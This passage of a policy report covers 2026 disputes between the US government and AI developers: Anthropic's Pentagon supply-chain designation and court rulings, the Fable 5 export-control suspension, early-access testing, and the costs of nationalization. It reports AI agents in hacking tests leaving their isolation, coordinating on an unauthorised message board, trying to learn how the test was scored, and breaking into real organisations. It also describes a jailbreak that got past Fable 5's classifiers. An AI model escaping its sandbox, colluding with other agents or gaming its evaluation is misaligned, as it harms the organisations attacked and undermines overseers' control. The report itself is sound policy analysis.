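The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not giving it a chance to respond first. A meeting might have cleared up Michael's mistake about access to installed models. The court found that section 3252 covers covert attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the court found no sign that he had considered any. The government conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had no basis in law.

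Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the designation under section 4713. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to the danger of a court managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

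On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the law by training it not to perform certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that on this reading only what the supplier does to the product matters, not the supplier's motive. Katsas agreed that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive, but held that section 4713, unlike section 3252, does not require one.

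The judges worried about a failure in combat. Katsas wrote that a critical defense system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They let Hegseth break with Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing each use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive. They also found that a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process. On free speech, they disagreed with Lin about the facts. They concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company publicly called for limits on AI.

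Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the law's list of dangers, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she argued that the phrase should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Under a broader reading, the government could designate any contractor that openly enforced a restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the majority's reading, that ability might make the company a supply-chain risk.

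The majority has a real textual argument, since Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other. Its evidence that Claude was unreliable looks weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited tasks Claude had refused to do for the government, even though Anthropic had since resolved the problems. The California ruling describes one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov.

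### After the two rulings

The Pentagon can now keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's decision still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, so a company that builds aircraft for the Air Force can use Claude for unrelated civilian work. Its lawyers may worry about accounting software that runs on Claude and handles both military and civilian work. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

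On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

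Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic won.

### A risk and a necessity

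In the same meeting, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its services because they were essential to national defense, and to exclude the company because it was a danger to national defense. He then let Claude remain in military systems for up to six more months. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin concluded that anyone who truly feared sabotage would not behave this way.

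The two positions do not always conflict. An unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a customer that can't easily do without it. The Pentagon could want Claude's abilities and also want to end its dependence on Anthropic. It would then need time to replace the model, which would explain the six months.

That explanation makes sense if a supplier might refuse a task, but not if it might secretly corrupt its own product. The government told the California court that it feared Anthropic might corrupt Claude, so its continued use of Claude weakened its case. In Washington, the government only had to show that Anthropic's restrictions might limit what Claude did, so its continued use mattered much less.

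### What other companies did

The clearest changes were among Anthropic's customers and partners. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Trade associations told the California court that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

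Anthropic feared the measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin blocked the widest of them within a month. Without her order, Amazon and Google might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so Anthropic's later reported valuation of more than $900 billion doesn't show that the measures were harmless.

There is less evidence that the designation changed the terms other AI developers offered. According to Rozenshtein, other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ban, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work. OpenAI still announced its own limits after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, though it may have left the Pentagon free to change them. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court.

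The September ruling may influence developers more than the ban did. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A developer that wants defense work can still set limits on its models, but it now has a reason to copy OpenAI and tie those limits to rules the government controls. A developer that wants limits the government can't change may have to stay out of defense work or build a separate military model without them.

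## April to December 2026: who decides when a model is released

The Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing how the military could use a model it already had. From April 2026, AI companies and the government also had to work out who decides when a new model is released.

### Claude Mythos Preview

That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic believed that no existing safeguards would make the model safe enough for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It gave access only to selected organisations, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, as Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports. Many of these organisations maintain software that other companies and public services depend on.

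Anthropic also offered to help the government defend itself against such models. The Cairo Review says that by early June, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

The Cairo Review argues that by withholding Mythos, Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too dangerous to treat as ordinary products. That is true, but someone can accept that a model is dangerous and still think its developer is the best judge of when to release it. The stronger argument for state involvement is that one company's restraint does not bind the others. If a competitor releases an equally capable model four months later, the first company's restraint has given people four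 months to repair their software.

In May, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary testing, but took it down soon after.

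### The order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He had reportedly heard objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the main difference between the two texts is that the government's early access to a model fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

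Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the new arrangement, which is voluntary. The director of the NSA uses secret tests to help decide how strong a model's hacking abilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access to it. The developer and officials together choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

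The 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to those partners, not when it releases the model to the public. If a company plans to give its partners a model on 1 September and release it to the public on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August, 60 days before public release.

In the order published by the White House, Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit covers only that section. Elsewhere in the order, he left agencies the powers that Congress had already given them, including control of exports.

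Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order without changing much. The industry still feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. This fear had some basis, because several AI executives reportedly believed that the government already expected early access to their models and regular consultation before a launch, whatever the order said. A company that needs export licences and government contracts may find such an expectation hard to ignore.

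### The suspension of Fable 5

Within two weeks, the government had shut down a model that was already on sale:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to organisations that already use Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
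| 18 June | Four members of the House ask the department for its legal basis and evidence |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government |
| 26 June | The government allows some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to both models |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block those that might help a hacker. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards.

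The suspension began with a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude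 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

### What the two sides say happened

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which Sacks gave. Sacks said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the department used export controls as a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official also blames the company's response and says it destroyed trust.

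Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model for a finding like this, almost nobody could release a new one.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

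Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but the government published nothing to contradict them. The company's first statement did not mention the exploit code, which made the report sound milder than it was. Even so, if a small older model can write the same code, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that code from hackers.

The complaint about Anthropic's response is harder to judge, because it depends on private conversations. A government that learns of a security hole from a company's own business partner has good reason to expect the company to fix it quickly. But according to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose ban on Anthropic was still before the courts, publicly celebrated the suspension. This made the suspension look to some people like another punishment.

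### Whether using a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security explains that officials have often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to China. A letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

Lutnick cited a regulation on exports to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But his order applied to every foreign national, including civilians in countries such as Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain how the models could be used for military intelligence. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

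The deeper legal problem is that export controls apply to things that leave the country or pass to a foreigner. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague who is not a permanent resident, the law can treat it as an export to Canada. A file of model weights fits this rule well. But when a nurse in Toronto sends the model a question, she receives only an answer, and the weights stay on American servers.

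The department's earlier rules suggest that her use of the model isn't an export. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. Its supporters evidently thought the existing law did not clearly cover such use.

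The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. It could also reply that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. Harvard Law Review finds the first reply weak because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct much of the original code from it. The second reply is better for the most dangerous answers, but it does not justify blocking every question, including the nurse's.

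Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised similar doubts in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that Congress requires for emerging technologies, and who decides whether a model can return. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

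Lutnick withdrew the restrictions within three weeks, so a court may never rule on them. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption exports ended in much the same way. Without a ruling, the government could use the same letter again.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the suspension on practical grounds. Its paper *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical point at which officials can stop the goods. This objection is strong for a model whose weights are already public, but weaker for Fable 5, because Anthropic ran the model on servers it could control and shut it down the same evening.

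### The terms of its return

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the method Amazon found. This change also led to more refusals of ordinary coding requests.

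Anthropic promised officials early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. The June order had made such access voluntary. Anthropic's promises were hardly voluntary after an 18-day shutdown, although it had let the government test its models for nearly two years and says it supports a law on the subject.

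Anthropic had asked for a legal process in which the government could block unsafe models, but it objected that this decision was neither transparent nor based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set standards and a procedure if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

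That criterion compares a model with those already available, so every new release makes the next one look less alarming. Five models could each add a little to what hackers can do, and none would score high, though the total increase might be large. A regulator would therefore need some fixed limits as well.

In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". The government had shown that it could take a leading model off the market in an evening, but it still had no published standard for when it would do so.

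### Proposals for public ownership

In early June, while officials were setting up voluntary testing, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, went further in its wording, referring to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than a plan for immediate action.

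At Anthropic's reported valuation of more than $900 billion, a 10% stake would have cost the government over $90 billion, about ten times what it paid for its share of Intel.

A passive stake like the Intel holding would have given the government no vote on releases. It would also have created a conflict of interest, because officials who delayed a model for safety reasons would have reduced the value of the government's investment.

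The better argument for public ownership is that if AI replaces a large amount of paid work, income will move from employees to the companies' shareholders, and a public holding would return some of it. People on the left have long made this case for other industries. A government can also collect the money through taxes, without choosing which companies to buy or carrying their losses, as France carried Bull's. Ownership has an advantage over taxes if the companies can easily move their profits abroad.

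Opponents of state control reply that it slows innovation. The Fable 5 suspension gives them some evidence, because it locked Anthropic's foreign researchers out of the models, including people who might have helped repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein warns that such rules would make it hard for American companies to hire from abroad. The Cairo Review adds that customers who fear sudden orders from Washington may prefer Chinese models with published weights, which nobody can switch off. These objections apply to any unpredictable control, so they are much weaker against a passive public shareholding than against another surprise letter.

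### AI agents that attacked real systems

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that they were probably its own agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking skills. Officials had feared that hackers would use Fable 5 for this kind of break-in.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

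On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

All of this happened in the companies' own tests, so requiring permission to release a model would not have prevented it. Under the June order, officials may examine a model before it reaches partners or the public, but they don't supervise the companies' experiments. To prevent such accidents, a government would have to set rules for testing and training, which neither the order nor export controls provided.

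Some AI company leaders then asked for a slower pace. In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta indicated that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

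Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. The government could have protected such an agreement under the Defense Production Act without taking over any company, but Trump did not want a slowdown.

### Why the government settled for an accord

Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed them on "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" the technology.

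On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, give a board committee responsibility for them, and hire independent auditors to check whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to try to keep their AI from getting into other people's computers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

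In terms of securitization theory, Amodei and his allies presented fast development as a danger, but the president, the only person who could have ordered an immediate response, did not accept that claim. He did accept the claim that the United States might fall behind. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who sees the danger this way would treat the agents' break-ins as a fault to repair, and would expect a takeover that delayed American companies to make the main problem worse.

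The companies' behaviour also made a takeover less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins and offered to let evaluators in, so the government did not have to seize anything to find out what had happened. The damage was also limited. If the agents had shut down a hospital or a power station, Trump would have found it much harder to dismiss the warnings.

Trump lacked a clear power to requisition AI companies, but the Fable 5 letter had shown that officials were willing to stretch an existing power when they wanted to act. They responded more harshly in June to a jailbreak that had done no known harm than in September to actual intrusions. The public record fits two explanations. One is that export law gave them an easy way to restrict foreign users but no obvious way to supervise a company's tests. The other is that Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration in June,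 whereas a response in September would have affected the whole industry.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had recently begun calling AI "super intelligence", regardless of how capable a system is, and an order of 29 September required agencies to do the same in many of their documents.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leading members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and written the memo that led to the company's exclusion. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

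The Force coordinates agencies and talks to companies, consumers, religious groups and others. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Force will also examine how companies report break-ins and similar incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Current law already let Lutnick suspend a model, but it did not require anyone to explain when he would do so again.

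Clayton's appointment strengthened the intelligence agencies' position. He oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The people who judge whether a model is dangerous therefore work closely with the people who would like to use it against other countries. These agencies know more about hacking than any other part of the government. But an agency that finds a model useful for attacking Chinese networks has a reason to want few others to get it. Outsiders cannot check the agency's judgment because its tests are secret.

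### Talks with China

According to the Cairo Review, Mythos was also the main reason that officials considered a dialogue between America and China on frontier models at the summit in Beijing in mid-May. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested an international AI body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China.

After another meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement a day later.

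An incident channel would be useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an act of war, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the officials would have to believe the explanation, and the NSA's reported use of Mythos gives them a reason to doubt it. The channel would also leave each government free to decide what its own companies release.

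In the United States, only Congress could replace voluntary testing and sudden letters with a fixed procedure. The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027, about four weeks before the Force's report is due.

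## December 2026: what would make a government go further

Neither the suspension of Fable 5 nor the break-ins by AI agents led Washington to take over an AI company. An essay in The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the US government further and five that could push China's. It does not match each development with a measure the government might take, but existing laws and the events of 2026 suggest likely ones.

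### Washington's triggers

A model might cross a widely recognised threshold of ability. The NSA's secret tests could reveal this, or a developer could announce that its own model was too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Officials would probably limit public access through an export-control letter or the early-access arrangement, while the security agencies kept using the model and adoption inside the government sped up.

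AI that improves itself without human help would be the hardest threshold to recognise. The Cairo Review says it may be less than a year away, but adds that nobody has clearly defined when it begins. If a company reported that its models now did most of its research, officials could argue for months about whether that was decisive, whereas the first atomic test left no doubt that the bomb worked. Officials who thought it was decisive might want to pause development to check the models, or to pool the country's chips and extend its lead.

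Loss of visibility means that officials learn too late about a large training run or a jump in a model's abilities, or cannot examine it independently. This happened on a small scale with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discovered that the agents were probably its own a week after the attack ended, so it could not have warned the government sooner. The government would probably respond to a loss of visibility by requiring companies to report, as Biden did in 2023 under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Reporting does not slow companies much, but officials who find something alarming may then restrict it.

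The armed forces could also come to depend on frontier models for hacking, targeting, logistics or warning of an attack. Signs of this would include an operation that stopped when a supplier withdrew, and company staff working inside government agencies. The Cairo Review says that Anthropic engineers already work within the NSA on cyber operations against China. The Pentagon would start with contract terms and could then issue a priority order. Of the four triggers, military dependence leads most directly to a takeover, because commanders would want the power to override a company's decisions. The Pentagon could instead buy from several companies, which costs much less than a takeover and weakens the case for controlling any one of them.

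The fourth trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, the discovery that Chinese developers were using large amounts of advanced computing abroad, or evidence that China had combined frontier models with its weapons in a way that threatened the American advantage. Such a shock favours acceleration, and the president could give AI suppliers the highest priority rating, bring power plants online faster and tighten export controls. But a strong Chinese model may not be enough to make the government go further. When DeepSeek released one close to the best American models in January 2025, Washington did not take over any companies.

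The essay does not include a serious accident among the four, although it later lists a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the conditions for full nationalization. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, thinks it would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or to build a large enough majority in Congress to override him. The shocks he imagines range in severity from agents that interrupt services people use every day to a system that nobody can fully shut down or a pandemic caused by AI.

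Wiblin expects an accident of this kind to change what politicians want from regulation. So far they have tried to make AI safer while interfering with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want them to interfere. Many more legislators would join the debate, most of them knowing little about AI, and they would need a simple message, which he predicts would be "ban superintelligence". An accident would therefore favour restraint, unless the president argued that only the government could be trusted with such systems. That argument would give the president grounds for a takeover that critics could not call a race with China.

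### Beijing's triggers

China's government already has more power over its companies, so the signs that it was going further would be different. The instruments and directions below are inferences from its conduct in 2025 and 2026:

| Trigger | What outsiders might observe | Likely instrument | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An indispensable company resists guidance on military, security or social matters | A founder disappears from public view or gives up control | New rights for state shareholders; state managers | Takeover |
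| A serious incident, such as a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or political unrest | A popular service closes without warning | Stricter registration; checks before training | Restraint |
| War, a Taiwan crisis or sanctions that cut off computing | Private customers lose access to data centres | Central allocation of chips; direct orders | Acceleration under state command |
| An American or allied breakthrough while China depends on private companies with other aims | Rival developers start working with one national laboratory | Pooled computing and state money | Acceleration, possibly takeover |
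| Loss of control over computing through offshore clusters, foreign clouds or foreign capital | Orders to bring work home or reverse investments | Export rules, investment reviews and travel limits | Restraint on companies' movements |

The Cairo Review considers the American breakthrough perhaps the most important of these. It also expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, deeper party involvement, compulsory government access and limits on foreign use of Chinese models. Beijing would seize a company only if such measures failed, or if the company became both central and unmanageable.

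The fifth trigger has partly occurred in the Manus case, and Beijing used the milder instruments, which fits the essay's prediction. The evidence on the first trigger is weaker. DeepSeek kept its independence after it gave up training on Huawei chips, but it gave up more because of technical problems than because it refused to use them.

Each government's actions could also prompt the other to go further. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and the presence of its engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. If an American merger led Beijing to merge its own developers, Washington could cite that response as the geopolitical shock that justified its decision.

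### The price of a company

Investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion in 2026. The administration requested about $1.45 trillion for defense for the 2027 fiscal year, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. About $1.1 trillion would come from annual spending bills and the other $350 billion from reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

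Buying Anthropic for $900 billion would therefore cost 62 percent of the whole defense request, or 82 percent of the ordinary part. A second company of the same value would bring the total to $1.8 trillion, more than the request. Google DeepMind has no separate market price because it belongs to Google.

These figures are minimums for a friendly purchase, since buyers usually pay a premium for a whole company. A 25 percent premium would raise Anthropic's price to $1.125 trillion. After a seizure, a court might value the company very differently, because the reported valuation is based on what investors recently paid for a small part of it.

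Other kinds of control cost much less:

| Kind of control | Calculation | Cost | Share of the $1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, outright | 2 × $900 billion | $1.8 trillion | 164% |
| One company, outright | $900 billion | $900 billion | 82% |
| A majority of existing shares | 51% of $900 billion | $459 billion | 42% |
| A minority stake | 10% of $900 billion | $90 billion | 8% |
| A temporary taking | $900 billion × 10% × 55/365 | $13.6 billion | 1.2% |
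| A right of access | $200 million over two years | $100 million a year | 0.01% |

The temporary taking is assumed to last 55 days, as long as Truman held the steel mills, and the rent is based on an assumed expected return to owners of 10 percent a year. The owners could also claim for customers who left. If those losses cut the company's value by a tenth, the claim would add $90 billion, far more than the rent. The price of access is the most the Pentagon could pay under its 2025 agreement with Anthropic. Ten times as much use would cost only about $1 billion a year.

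The cost of a stake also depends on whether the government buys new or existing shares. It bought new shares in Intel, so its money went to the company rather than to other shareholders. Acquiring half of a company worth $900 billion this way would cost $900 billion, because the investment would double the company's value. A tenth would cost $100 billion, compared with $90 billion for existing shares.

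With access alone, the military can get most of what it needs from an existing model at a tiny fraction of the price of buying the company. Access does not let officials keep the model from anyone else, but they can restrict a release without buying anything, as they did with Fable 5, and might owe no compensation. Buying the company makes more financial sense if it keeps its value, since the government could sell it later. If researchers and customers left and the company lost a third of its value as a result, taxpayers would lose $300 billion.

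Congress would also have to approve the money. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that the $350 billion reconciliation bill appears to have reached a dead end. If Congress will not pass that bill, it is unlikely to spend $900 billion on one AI company. The stalled request also matters for a more modest kind of control. MeriTalk says it includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which would let the Pentagon run licensed models without depending on a commercial cloud.

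### Staff, suppliers, investors and voters

Even if the government takes a company's shares, offices and model weights, it cannot make the researchers stay. A purchase might encourage them to leave by turning their shares into cash. If half of them resigned, the existing model would keep working, but the next one might arrive late or not at all. Resignations are therefore a stronger obstacle to a takeover meant to speed up development than to one meant to secure an existing model.

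A government that bought Anthropic would not own the data centres Anthropic's models run on, which belong largely to Amazon and Google. It would have to keep those companies cooperative or compel them as well. If it controlled the cloud providers, it could also stop a developer's training run without acting against the developer directly. The Cairo Review notes that Amazon's warning about Fable 5 gave a cloud provider something like a regulator's role, and expects developers, cloud companies and the government to control releases together.

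A takeover would also affect foreign governments. Qatar's state investment fund and Singapore's GIC both invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Foreign owners can claim compensation in American courts, and Singapore's free trade agreement with the United States may also let GIC seek international arbitration. Such claims are unlikely to stop a president in a crisis, but seizing property from friendly states would make it harder to ask them for money, chips or electricity afterwards.

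Courts can act quickly when the legal basis is weak. A judge in California blocked the government-wide ban on Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. The appeals court in Washington later upheld a narrower measure that relied on a different statute, so the outcome can depend on which law the government uses. Judges are a bigger obstacle to seizing a company than to excluding it from contracts.

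Polls show more support for restraining AI than for accelerating it. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly. These answers are weak evidence about support for nationalization, because someone who wants stronger rules may still oppose public ownership. But they suggest that a president who merged the companies to speed up development would have to persuade a sceptical public.

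### How likely is a takeover?

According to the Cairo Review, the United States is not close to formal nationalization, and China may be farther from it than many American analysts assume. It gives no probabilities. Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, also without giving a probability, and officials and companies could disagree about whether a set of contracts amounted to such a project.

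The forecasters and policy experts at the workshop gave an average chance of 34 percent that a government-led project would build advanced AI, assuming that an American developer was the first to build it, by 2035. That estimate covers more than nationalization, because the government could lead such a project without owning a share.

The figure is also conditional on an American developer reaching that level first by 2035. Someone who thought there was a 70 percent chance of that would multiply the two probabilities and get a 24 percent chance of both happening. The policy experts' average was higher than the forecasters', but with only eleven participants and very wide confidence intervals, the gap could easily be due to who happened to attend.

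None of this is a sound basis for estimating the probability of nationalization in a particular year. A better question would be about an event anyone could check, such as whether the US government will hold more than half the voting shares of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI by the end of 2028. Takeovers without ownership are more likely and would need a separate question.

### Dates that could change the law

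Several American deadlines fall within two months of each other. This was their status on 4 December 2026:

| Date | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | The DPA's main powers and the government's funding expire | Congress has not passed an extension |
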